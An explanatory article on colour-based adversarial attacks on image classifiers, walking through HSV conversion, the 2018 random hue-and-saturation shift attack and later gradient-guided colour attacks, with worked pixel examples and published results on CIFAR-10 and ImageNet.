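# Hue and saturation attacks on image classifiers

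## Hue, saturation, brightness and how a classifier is fooled

Hue and saturation attacks make an image classifier give a wrong label by changing the colours of a picture while the object in it stays recognisable. An image classifier is a program that takes the numbers in a digital image and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures. If someone recolours a picture of a green frog to make the frog purple, a person still recognises it as a frog, but the classifier may not. Researchers have studied the effect since at least 2018, partly as a security problem and partly to learn how much classifiers depend on colour.

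The recoloured frog is an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong. The term covers any input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it but a person would still give it the original label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists forerunners going back to 1988, including attacks on spam filters in 2004, and credits Szegedy and colleagues with the name. In 2013, Szegedy's group and Biggio's group independently found that an attacker can compute the alteration from the model's gradients. For each number in the image, the gradient gives how much the classifier's error would rise or fall if that number increased slightly.

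### The usual attack: a change too small to notice

Most work on adversarial examples looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, write the problem down before departing from it:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

Here x is the image as a long list of numbers, F is the classifier, and δ is a list of changes, one for each number in the image. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. *ColorFool* (2019), a paper on recolouring attacks, describes the common choices of norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L0 norm is the number of pixels that change, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

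In practice many attackers turn the problem round. They fix a limit ε in advance and look for the most damaging image inside it:

maximise L(F(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where y is the true label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. An attack of this kind is norm-bounded. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes the gradient of the loss, keeps only its signs, and moves every value in the image by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Iterative versions take many smaller steps and pull the image back inside the limit whenever it strays out.

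*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, follows common practice in setting the limit ε to 16/255 under the L∞ norm. Digital images usually store each pixel's red, green and blue (RGB) components as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attack can change each component by up to 16 in either direction. For example, a burnt-orange pixel with the components (200, 80, 40) could end up with red anywhere from 184 to 216, green from 64 to 96 and blue from 24 to 56.

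The limit ε has to be low because each component changes independently. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) point out in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* that with a larger ε, these separate changes could obscure the image with noise. Colour attacks exploit another of the paper's observations, that a uniform change to the whole image, such as darkening a photograph, can be much larger before anyone notices it.

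### What the attacker can see, and how to count success

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, including its parameters and gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs, which may be confidence scores or only the final label. A transfer attack works without querying the victim model. The attacker builds adversarial images against a different model, called the surrogate, and hopes that they also fool the victim.

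Success in the white-box setting is a poor predictor of transfer to other models. Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and tested the resulting images on other models. An iterative gradient attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images. The same images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, which has a quite different transformer design, only 7.5% of the time. The cruder one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but VGG-16 on 54.6%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model the attacker had access to and whether the attack was untargeted, where any wrong label counts, or targeted, where the attacker must produce a particular wrong label.

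Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that are misclassified, but papers differ over which images they count. Wang and colleagues' formula divides by the total number of adversarial images. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the victim model classified correctly before the attack, which excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The difference matters for weak models because, under the first formula, a classifier that is wrong on 10% of clean images would produce a 10% success rate even if the attack changed nothing.

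Robust accuracy looks at the same events from the defender's side: it is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calls it adversarial accuracy and notes that it depends jointly on how good the model was to begin with and on how well it resists. If the success rate counts only initially correct images, the two measures are tied by simple arithmetic:

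robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A model with 90% clean accuracy has 18% robust accuracy against an attack with an 80% success rate. High robust accuracy warrants some suspicion because it measures resistance to one attack, and a better attack may lower it. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

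### From red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value

RGB is convenient for screens, but few people could say offhand which mixture of red, green and blue light makes brown. *Color Gamut Transform Pairs* (Smith, 1978) described an alternative, usually called HSV, that imitates a painter who picks a pure pigment and then lightens it with white or darkens it with black. Painting programs had already used it for about four years. The HSV coordinates are hue, the position on the colour wheel; saturation, how colourful the pixel is; and value, a measure of brightness.

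With R, G and B scaled to run from 0 to 1, write V for the largest of the three and X for the smallest. Then:

- Value = V
- Saturation S = (V − X) / V
- Hue H = 60° × (G − B) / (V − X), if red is the largest component
- Hue H = 60° × (2 + (B − R) / (V − X)), if green is the largest
- Hue H = 60° × (4 + (R − G) / (V − X)), if blue is the largest

If the red formula gives a negative angle, one adds 360°. Smith pictures X as the amount of grey in the colour. Removing that grey leaves at most two primaries, and the proportion between them determines the hue.

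For the burnt-orange pixel (200, 80, 40), the largest component is 200 and the smallest is 40. Value is 200/255, or about 0.78. Saturation is (200 − 40)/200 = 0.8. Red is the largest component, so hue is 60° × (80 − 40)/(200 − 40) = 60° × 0.25 = 15°, a little way from red towards yellow. Many programs give hue on a scale from 0 to 1, where 15° becomes 15/360, or about 0.042.

When converting from HSV back to RGB, the largest component equals V and the smallest equals V × (1 − S). The hue determines which component is which and where the middle one lies between the other two. For this pixel, the smallest component is 200 × 0.2 = 40. The hue is a quarter of the way from red (0°) to yellow (60°), so green is a quarter of the way from 40 to 200, at 80.

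Hue is circular. It runs from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red, so hues of 359° and 1° are almost the same colour. Adding 30° to a hue of 350° must therefore give 20°. On a scale from 0 to 1, a program does this by keeping only the fractional part of the sum (the sum "modulo 1").

Greys have no hue. If R, G and B are equal, V − X is zero and the hue formula divides by zero. Smith's published code, *The HSV-RGB Transform Pair*, returns UNDEFINED in that case, while other software often stores a hue of 0. The choice makes no difference while saturation stays at zero, because rotating a grey pixel's hue leaves it grey, but it matters once someone raises the saturation. If a mid-grey pixel (128, 128, 128) has a stored hue of 0, adding 0.3 to its saturation changes it to roughly (128, 90, 90), a dull red.

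Saturation must stay between 0 and 1. Raising the example pixel's saturation from 0.8 to 1.1 would make its blue component 200 × (1 − 1.1) = −20, which no screen can show. A saturation below 0 would make the component that should be smallest exceed the largest. Programs therefore clip saturation, setting anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0. Clipping can erase differences in colourfulness. For example, two pixels with saturations of 0.8 and 0.9 both end at 1 after an increase of 0.3.

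### Value is not lightness

Value depends only on a pixel's largest color component, so colors with the same value can differ in brightness. Smith gives the example of red, yellow and white. Hosseini and Poovendran's random-shift attack moves the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same random amounts and holds value fixed, roughly on the reasoning that value carries the light and dark of the picture while hue and saturation only color it.

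A better estimate of brightness weights the components by how bright they look. Smith gives the weights of the American television standard: 0.30 for red, 0.59 for green and 0.11 for blue. With these weights, pure yellow has a brightness of 0.89 and pure blue 0.11, although both have value 1. The table shows the brightness of the burnt-orange pixel, calculated with the same weights, as its hue rotates and its saturation and value stay fixed. The brightness figures are only a rough guide, because stored pixel values are not proportional to physical light.

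| Hue rotation | New hue | Red, green, blue | Largest change in a component | Weighted brightness (0–255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15° | 200, 80, 40 | 0 | 112 |
| 6° | 21° | 200, 96, 40 | 16 | 121 |
| 30° | 45° | 200, 160, 40 | 80 | 159 |
| 120° | 135° | 40, 200, 80 | 160 | 139 |
| 240° | 255° | 80, 40, 200 | 160 | 70 |

Value is 200/255 in every row, but the highest estimated brightness is more than twice the lowest. Rotating hue at constant value therefore also changes which parts of a picture are light and which are dark. Two neighbouring areas that differed clearly in brightness may become almost equally bright, and an edge between them can fade.

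The best-known perceptual colour spaces are CIELAB and CIELUV. Both have one coordinate for lightness and two for colour (a and b in CIELAB, u and v in CIELUV), so the colour can change while the lightness stays fixed. In both, the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches the difference a person sees. RGB lacks this property, and Laidlaw and Feizi describe RGB distance as only weakly correlated with perceived difference. They also tried HSV, but found it no more perceptually accurate and hard to differentiate, which is a problem for gradient-based attacks.

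*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack that measures its changes by perceptual colour distance. The attack can therefore make changes that are larger in RGB terms yet remain imperceptible. The survey still counts it as norm-bounded.

### Why a size limit does not fit a change of hue

The table also shows that the usual limit suits colour badly. For this pixel, a 6° rotation reaches the limit of 16 steps, and a 30° rotation, which turns burnt orange into mustard yellow, reaches five times the limit. For small rotations, one component changes by (V − X)/60 per degree, so the size of the change depends on how colourful and bright the pixel is. Pure red (255, 0, 0) reaches the limit in under 4°. A full rotation of a near-grey pixel such as (130, 125, 120) never changes any component by more than 10.

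An L∞ limit of 16/255 allows any hue rotation in the dull parts of a photograph but almost none in the vivid parts, so it does not correspond to "a small change of hue". The L0 and L2 norms have the same problem. Shifting the hue of a whole image changes nearly every coloured pixel, which makes the L0 norm very large, and the L2 norm adds up those changes.

Researchers adopt the norm limit so that they can compare attacks and prove things about defences, but a person with photo-editing software has no reason to obey it. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images with their correct labels, typically uses norm-bounded images. Certified defences prove that no change within a given norm limit can alter the model's prediction. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, observe that attackers can get round both defences by exceeding the norm limit. The model may still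 classify an image outside the limit correctly, but the proof does not cover that image, so someone has to test it.

An attack that accepts no norm limit on pixel changes is called unrestricted. The name is a little misleading, because the attack must still preserve the picture's meaning. Otherwise the attacker could replace the frog with a photograph of a truck. Definitions differ in how much they require. Hosseini and Poovendran require that the image still show the same object to a human viewer. *ColorFool* also requires that the colours look natural, which a purple frog's probably don't. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) aims for natural-looking images that are deliberately far from the original in norm distance. Fazlija and colleagues, who supply a formal definition and a procedure for testing images on people, also require the same object. Instead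 of natural colours as such, they require that people's average rating of how modified an image looks be nearly the same for the altered images as for the originals. All of these conditions ultimately depend on human judgement, whereas a program can check a norm limit with one subtraction per component.

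## The 2018 attack with random hue and saturation shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran write the human viewer into the problem itself. The usual formulation looks for the smallest change that alters the label, but theirs contains no measure of size:

find x* such that Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

F is the classifier and Ω is the human visual system. The first condition requires a person to see the same object in the altered image x* as in the original x. Any x* that meets this condition and changes the classifier's output qualifies, however far it is from x. Under this definition, an unaltered image that the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example with zero perturbation.

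The attack dropped the size limit for a practical reason. Several defences of the time either filtered out the artificial pattern that a small computed perturbation leaves in an image or trained the model to ignore it. Shifting an image's colours does not produce this pattern.

Nobody can write Ω down as a formula, so an attacker needs a type of change that people can reliably ignore when identifying what an image shows. The same research group had already tried one such change.

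### Negative images

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives. A negative replaces each colour component X, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − X. They introduced the phrase "semantic adversarial examples" and suggested changing colour, size, brightness or orientation as other ways to produce them.

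| Test images | Who classifies | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | small convolutional network | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | shallowest network tried | 78.2% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | deepest network tried | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| German traffic signs, colour | convolutional network | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| German traffic signs, greyscale | convolutional network | 98.1% | 12.3% |
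| German traffic signs, colour | ten people | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| German traffic signs, greyscale | ten people | 98.0% | 96.4% |

The ten participants had a chart of the signs to match against, and nobody had told them that negatives would appear. Their accuracy fell by between one and two percentage points. The network's 12.7% accuracy on colour signs is only a little better than the 3.8% or so expected from random guessing.

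Hosseini and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 to its varied colours. The birds in the training set come in many colours, so a network may learn to rely less on colour, whereas a given traffic sign nearly always looks the same. This is plausible, though the data sets differ in many other ways. Ordinary data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, did not help. After the researchers added shifted and mirrored digits to MNIST, accuracy on negatives dropped further, to 12.4%.

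These results are weaker evidence about hue than they may seem, because the network did just as badly on greyscale signs, which have no hue to change. The reversal of light and dark is therefore enough to explain the failure on signs. A colour negative reverses light and dark and also shifts hues halfway round the colour wheel. It turns black into white, and the burnt-orange pixel (200, 80, 40) into (55, 175, 215), a light blue. The 2018 attack shifts hue without reversing light and dark. It also lets the attacker try different shifts, whereas a photograph has only one negative to try.

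### From shape bias to one shift for the whole image

Hosseini and Poovendran argue that people will still recognise objects after a change of colour because of shape bias, the tendency to name objects by their shape. They cite a 1988 study of early word learning by Landau, Smith and Jones. In the introduction they write that the study found shape to matter more than "size or texture", but in the section on method they write that it matters more than colour, and only this second version directly supports their argument.

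From this they conclude that a classifier should recognise recoloured objects too. This is a standard for judging classifiers, not a prediction of how they will behave. The paper cites evidence that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also have a shape bias. A network with a strong enough shape bias would resist the attack, but later experiments have complicated this account.

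HSV provides the next step. Since the paper takes value to carry the structure of the object, a condition that a program can check takes the place of Ω:

find x* such that x*_V = x_V and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

where the subscript V means the value of every pixel. The human viewer has now dropped out of the problem. Whether two images with the same value really show the same object to a person is an assumption, and the paper offers sample pictures in support of it but no test with people.

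To satisfy this condition without adding visible noise, Hosseini and Poovendran shift the hue of every pixel by the same amount, δ_H, and the saturation of every pixel by the same amount, δ_S. Random shifts chosen separately for each pixel would also satisfy it, but they would turn a clear sky into coloured speckle. With a common shift, pixels that shared a hue still share one, and hues that were 40° apart stay 40° apart, so a smooth blue sky becomes a smooth purple sky. The common shift also makes the search much smaller. For a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the attack chooses two numbers instead of the 2,048 that separate shifts would require.

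Saturation needs some restraint as well, because a large decrease leaves a grey picture and a large increase a garish one. The final version of the problem asks for the smallest shift in saturation that works:

minimise |δ_S| subject to

- x*_H = (x_H + δ_H) mod 1
- x*_S = clip(x_S + δ_S, 0, 1)
- x*_V = x_V
- F(x*) ≠ F(x)

The objective has no penalty on δ_H, so a purple frog scores as well as one in a slightly different green.

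### The algorithm, step by step

Hosseini and Poovendran solve this with a random search. The attacker supplies the classifier, an image and a maximum number of trials N, which they set to 1,000. The trials run from i = 0 to i = N − 1.

1. Convert the image to HSV.
2. Draw δ_H uniformly between 0 and 1, so that every rotation of the colour wheel is equally likely.
3. Draw δ_S uniformly between −i/N and i/N. On the first trial both ends of this interval are 0, so only the hue changes. By trial i = 100 the saturation shift can reach 0.1 in either direction, and by the last trial it can reach almost 1.
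4. Add δ_H to the hue of every pixel and keep the fractional part, which wraps the hue round the colour wheel.
5. Add δ_S to the saturation of every pixel and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Combine the new hue and saturation with the old value and give the picture to the classifier. If the label has changed, return the picture and stop.
7. Otherwise go on to the next trial. If all N trials fail, return nothing.

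The search doesn't truly minimise |δ_S|, because it stops at the first success, and another hue might have worked with a smaller saturation shift. The widening interval only makes it likely that an early success has a small saturation shift. The range of hue shifts stays the same throughout, so they average 90° on every trial, measured the shorter way round the colour wheel.

The attacker needs only the classifier's output label, so this is a black-box attack. The attack can take up to 1,000 queries per image.

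The burnt-orange pixel (200, 80, 40) has a hue of 15°, or about 0.042. If the first trial draws δ_H = 1/3, the new hue is 0.375, or 135°, and the pixel becomes (40, 200, 80), a strong green. A draw of 0.98 would take the hue to 1.022, which wraps around to 0.022, or about 8°, a redder orange. On a later trial, a hue shift of 1/3 might come with δ_S = 0.1, which gives (20, 200, 65). With δ_S = 0.3, the saturation would be 1.1, so the program clips it to 1 and the pixel becomes (0, 200, 50).

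### What holding value fixed protects

In all these versions the largest component is still 200, so value is unchanged. But the pixel's luma (its weighted brightness) rises from about 112 for the orange to about 139 for the first green, so the attack preserves brightness only in the HSV sense.

This can affect the structure that value is supposed to carry. When the burnt-orange pixel is next to a pale green one, (120, 200, 153), their lumas are about 112 and 171, a clear contrast. After a hue shift of 1/3, the orange becomes green and the pale green becomes violet, (153, 120, 200), and both have a luma of about 139. A person can still tell the green from the violet, but the contrast in brightness is gone. Both pixels had a value of 200 before and after the shift, so the value channel never contained this edge, and holding value fixed could not preserve the edge.

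If the software stores the hue of greys and whites as 0, any increase in saturation gives them all the same tint, determined by δ_H. With δ_H = 1/3 and δ_S = 0.2, a white cloud (255, 255, 255) turns pale green (204, 255, 204). The colour change is still smooth, as Hosseini and Poovendran wanted, but that isn't enough to make a green cloud look natural.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on three CIFAR-10 networks. The last column below is calculated from the relation between robust accuracy and attack success rate, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

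| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 with ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Robust model of Madry and colleagues | 87.3% | 8.4% | 90% |
| VGG-16 trained on colour-shifted images as well | 89.9% | 69.1% | 23% |

The second row was partly a check on the attack itself. Madry and colleagues had trained their network to withstand small worst-case perturbations, so it should have resisted the colour shifts if they worked by adding something like adversarial noise. But its accuracy under attack was only 8.4%, according to the paper's table and discussion of results (the introduction gives 8.6%). For this network at least, robustness inside a norm limit evidently gave little protection against a change that goes far outside it.

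For the third row, the researchers trained VGG-16 on original images and copies with randomly shifted hue and saturation, with δ_S anywhere between −1 and 1. This helped a great deal but lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.7 points. They caution that the network may have learned to handle this one transformation without learning anything deeper about objects. If so, some other change that preserves meaning would probably still fool it, though they did not test this.

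Hosseini and Poovendran also ran a targeted version, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong label. It succeeded 35.4% of the time on images that VGG-16 had classified correctly. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each image, so the attacker could reach a little over three of them on average. In one example from their figures, three different shifts make the network label the same ship as an automobile, a bird and a horse. The success rate is low compared with targeted white-box attacks, but the attacker here can adjust only two numbers.

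The evidence comes from one data set of very small pictures, with ten classes that are easy to tell apart, so recolouring is less likely to change the correct label. In their work on negatives, Hosseini and colleagues had warned that the label might not be preserved in a collection like ImageNet, which has many closely related classes. The lack of a human test matters more, because half of the original problem concerned Ω, human judgement of the image. The paper describes its images as "smooth and natural-looking", but later researchers dispute this.

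### Why a thousand trials matter

The 5.7% figure is VGG-16's accuracy after an attacker has had up to 1,000 attempts at each image and needed only one to work, not its accuracy when each image is recoloured once. The first attempt, which changes only hue, fooled the network on a little more than 14% of images, so a single random recolouring left most predictions unchanged.

Suppose that for a given image a fraction p of all possible shifts fool the classifier, and that each trial is an independent draw. All N trials fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

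1 − (1 − p)^N

| Share of shifts that fool the classifier (p) | 1 trial | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 14% | 14% | 77.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If only hue mattered, p = 1% would correspond to 3.6° of the colour wheel. A classifier could be right over the other 356.4° and still almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 trials.

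The formula simplifies the attack by treating p as constant. The saturation interval widens as the search goes on, so each trial has its own probability of success p_i, and the exact chance that the attack succeeds is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). An image that resists every pure change of hue may still be misclassified later, when the attack tries larger saturation shifts.

It also describes one image at a time, and images differ. The 14% is an average over the test set. If p were 14% for every image, 20 trials would cause a misclassification for about 95% of them, and 1,000 trials would do so for practically all. But after 1,000 trials, the attack had still failed on about 6% of the images that VGG-16 first classified correctly. For those images, the shifts that cause errors must be very rare or absent. Nearly grey images are likely candidates, since shifting their hue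 hardly changes them, but the paper doesn't report which images these were.

And the calculation counts any change of label as a success, whether or not a person would still recognise the object.

The colour-trained network did better than its 69.1% might suggest, because an image can have at most about 7 failing shifts in every 10,000 if it is to have even a 50% chance of surviving 1,000 independent trials. In the 2017 tests, a single negative of each picture, with no search, lowered the accuracy of the deepest CIFAR-10 network by 36 points. A single hue shift seems to be a much milder change than a negative, and the random-shift attack gets most of its strength from repeated tries.

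### Other names and later tests

Other papers use several names for the random-shift attack, which makes their results hard to look up. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls it SAE. *ColorFool* calls it SemanticAdv, shortened to SemAdv or SA. Fazlija and colleagues also use SemanticAdv and SemAdv.

SemanticAdv is also the name of a different attack. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) uses a generative model to edit one attribute of a picture, such as the hair colour or expression of a face, and then searches among blends of the edited and unedited versions for one that fools the model under attack. Its main target is face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Changing black hair to blonde alters colour in only one part of the picture and requires a trained image generator, whereas the random-shift attack needs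 only a few lines of arithmetic.

Later tests partly answer the complaint about a single small data set. *ColorFool* reports a re-implementation, with the same limit of 1,000 trials, that changed the predictions of ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and the older AlexNet on 89%, 93% and 99% of ImageNet images. Success rates on photographs of scenes were similar. Yuan and colleagues attacked four ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, including ResNet-18, and reported error rates between 78% and 93%. Those figures include images the networks got wrong before any attack, which made up between 11% and 19% of the total.

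By contrast, the attack succeeded on only 14.2% of images when Fazlija and colleagues ran it with 1,000 trials per image on an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training with a norm limit of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the same general kind of training had given the model of Madry and colleagues almost no protection. It also didn't help in *ColorFool*'s CIFAR-10 tests, where the attack succeeded 87% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-110 and 97% of the time against one with adversarial training and a modified loss.

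Part of the gap may come from the choice of images. Fazlija and colleagues used only images that their model classified correctly and that showed a single ImageNet object, which probably removed many of the images that are easy to attack. This probably doesn't explain all of the gap, because the experiments also differ in image size, number of classes and training details, and nobody has varied these one at a time. For now, it seems safe to say that norm-bounded adversarial training gives no protection against colour shifts in the CIFAR-10 models that researchers have tested, but not to extend that claim to models in general.

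The shifted images also transfer fairly well to other models, considering that the search uses only one. In *ColorFool*'s ImageNet tests, images made against ResNet-50 changed ResNet-18's prediction 54% of the time, compared with 12% for an iterative gradient attack. *ColorFool* attributes this to the large colour changes across the whole picture, including the parts that matter most to a classifier.

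Yuan and colleagues include a test that helps separate the effects of colour and brightness. VGG-19 misclassified 45.8% of shifted images made against Inception-v3, another convolutional network, compared with 11.4% of clean images. When the researchers converted the images to greyscale first, it misclassified 33.6% of the shifted images and 26.7% of the clean ones. The increase in error due to the attack fell from about 34 points to about 7, so most of it seems to come from colour itself. The remaining 7 points may reflect changes in luma, which can occur even when value is fixed and which survive the conversion to grey. Greyscale conversion has a serious drawback as a defence, because it more than doubles the error rate on clean images.

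## Gradient-guided hue, saturation and brightness attacks, including those of 2023

The random-shift attack draws each shift without using the results of earlier ones. If a hue shift of 40° nearly fools the classifier and a shift of 200° leaves it completely confident, the next shift is still as likely to be near 200° as near 40°. An attacker with white-box access can do better, because the gradient shows whether a slightly larger shift would raise or lower the classifier's loss.

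Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built attacks of this kind for hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and the tilt of the picture. The work appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2023. Where Hosseini and Poovendran drew shifts at random until the label changed, this attack solves a maximisation problem:

maximise L(F(A(x; δ)), y) subject to a ≤ δ ≤ b

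A is one kind of change, such as a hue shift, and δ is the single number that sets its strength. The problem looks like the norm-bounded one, except that the limits a and b apply to δ and not to the pixels. The attack starts from a random δ inside the range and repeats one update:

δ ← clip(δ + η × sign(dL/dδ), a, b)

This is projected gradient descent, the iterative norm-bounded attack, applied to a single number with step size η. In their tests, Hsiung and colleagues allow up to T = 10 steps, stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label, and set η = 2.5 × (b − a) / 2T.

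### The four colour changes

The formulas in the table use pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and hue in degrees. The step sizes use the rule above with T = 10.

| Change | What the attack computes | Range of δ | Value of δ that changes nothing | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | H + δ for every pixel | −180° to 180° | 0° | 45° |
| Saturation | clip(S × δ, 0, 1) for every pixel | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 | 0.075 |
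| Brightness | clip(x + δ, 0, 1) for every RGB component | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Contrast | clip(x × δ, 0, 1) for every RGB component | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 | 0.075 |

This attack multiplies each pixel's saturation, whereas the random-shift attack adds the same amount to every pixel. Multiplying saturation leaves grey and white pixels unchanged, because their saturation is zero, so a white cloud can't pick up a tint. The burnt-orange pixel (200, 80, 40) becomes (200, 116, 88) at the lower limit and (200, 50, 0) at the upper limit, where clipping cuts its saturation from 1.04 to 1.

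Brightness differs from value here because changing it can also change saturation. Adding 0.2 raises each component by 51 steps and turns the burnt orange into (251, 131, 91). This raises its value but lowers its saturation from 0.8 to about 0.64, so the pixel looks washed out. Subtracting 0.2 gives (149, 29, 0), with the blue component clipped at zero.

The contrast formula is also slightly unusual because it multiplies every colour component by the same factor, whereas photo-editing programs commonly scale differences from a middle grey. A factor of 1.3 therefore brightens the whole picture, and bright areas gain most. In HSV terms, the formula multiplies value and leaves hue and saturation unchanged, at least until a component reaches its maximum. Of the four changes, the one called contrast is the closest to a pure change of value.

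The hue formula printed in the paper clips the new hue to the range from 0° to 360°, whereas the random-shift attack wraps it round the colour wheel. This is a flaw because a shift of 180° would send every hue beyond cyan to 360°, turning both blue sky and magenta flowers red. The software may well wrap the hue correctly, but the paper doesn't discuss the difference. The examples below avoid the problem by using shifts that keep every hue below 360°.

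### What the gradient needs from HSV

An ordinary norm-bounded attack already computes how the loss responds to each red, green and blue component. To get the gradient for a hue shift, the attacker multiplies each of these responses by the rate at which the shift changes that component, then adds up the products:

dL/dδ = sum over all pixels and components c of (∂L/∂c) × (dc/dδ)

The rate dc/dδ comes from the HSV-to-RGB conversion. It is (V − X)/60 per degree for the one component that is changing and zero for the other two, so vivid, bright pixels dominate the sum and grey pixels contribute nothing.

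Every 60° around the hue wheel, a different colour component starts to change. At yellow, for example, green stops rising and red begins to fall. The gradient has no single value at these points, but software can use the slope from either side, and the pixels in a picture with many hues reach them at different hue shifts. Clipping does more harm because once a pixel's saturation has reached 1, a slightly larger saturation factor has no effect on it, so the pixel no longer contributes to the gradient.

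Laidlaw and Feizi's complaint that HSV is hard to differentiate concerns the opposite conversion, from RGB to HSV. The hue formula divides by V − X, so a tiny change in one component of a near-grey pixel changes its hue a lot. Adding one step of green changes the hue of the burnt-orange pixel by 0.375° and that of the near-grey pixel (130, 125, 120) by 6°. Exact greys are a problem because they have no hue, and black is also a problem because the saturation formula divides by V, which is zero there. The slope can also change suddenly when a different component becomes the largest or smallest.

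An attacker who shifts the hue of one fixed photograph can avoid differentiating the awkward conversion from RGB to hue. The original hues are constants, so a program computes them once and needs gradients only for the conversion back to RGB. Gradients through the first conversion matter when the attacker adjusts several changes together and an earlier one, such as brightness, feeds into a later change of hue.

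### One step with numbers

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, the burnt orange (200, 80, 40) and the pale green (120, 200, 153), and the attack starts at δ = 30°. The pixels are then (200, 160, 40) and (120, 200, 193). One more degree would raise the first pixel's green component by 160/60, or about 2.67 steps, and the second pixel's blue component by 80/60, or about 1.33.

Say the classifier's loss rises by 0.002 for each step of green in the first pixel and falls by 0.001 for each step of blue in the second. (These two figures are invented; in practice they come from the network.) Then

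dL/dδ = 0.002 × 2.67 − 0.001 × 1.33 ≈ 0.004 per degree

The result is positive, so the attack adds 45° and δ becomes 75°. The pixels turn into (120, 200, 40), a yellowish green, and (120, 147, 200), a greyish blue. The attack then runs the classifier on the new picture and computes a new gradient.

The attack used only the sign of the gradient, not its size. It also based a large shift, 45°, on a slope measured at one point. The orange pixel's green component stops rising after the first 15°, when its hue reaches 60°, so the original slope is a poor guide to the loss over the remaining 30°.

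Long steps also limit which hue shifts the attack can test. From 30° it can move to 75°, 120° and 165°, after which clipping holds it at 180°. In ten steps it can test at most eleven shifts, counting the first, so the search is coarse. Hsiung and colleagues describe the loss as "highly complex and non-convex", meaning that it has several separate peaks. They report that success falls by about 2% if the attack continues after finding a wrong label, presumably because it sometimes steps off a hue that had worked.

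### Results on an ordinary ImageNet network

Hsiung and colleagues tested each change separately on a normally trained ResNet-50. The success rates are based only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack on ImageNet ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.1% | – |
| hue | 50.9% | 34.3% |
| saturation | 72.5% | 4.9% |
| brightness | 69.2% | 9.5% |
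| contrast | 71.8% | 5.9% |
| tilting the picture by up to 10° | 68.2% | 12.2% |
| norm-bounded noise, limit 4/255 | 0.0% | 100% |

The success rates are slightly higher than the accuracies imply, probably because the network classifies some images correctly only after the change.

The norm-bounded attack in the bottom row, included for comparison, can change each component by at most 4 steps out of 255. It still fools the network every time, because it adjusts about 150,000 components separately. The hue attack can shift the hue by any amount, but it controls only one number.

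The hue attack also looks weak compared with the random search, which fooled a ResNet-50 on 89% of ImageNet images in *ColorFool*'s tests, though in that separate experiment the random search had far more trials and could also change saturation. The comparison is worse on CIFAR-10, where the hue attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 14.4% of images. Hosseini and Poovendran's first random hue, with no search, fooled VGG-16 about as often. The networks differ, so this doesn't show that the gradient is useless. But an attacker hardly needs it to choose a single hue shift, since trying all 360 whole degrees would cover the color wheel more thoroughly than ten long steps. Gradients become useful once the attacker has several numbers to choose.

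### Why hue does the most damage

A ranking that puts hue first partly reflects the limits on each change, because hue is allowed the widest range. It may take any value, while saturation can change by at most 30% and brightness by at most a fifth of the scale. For the burnt-orange pixel, changing the hue can shift a component by up to 160 steps, compared with at most 48 for saturation, 51 for brightness and 60 for contrast.

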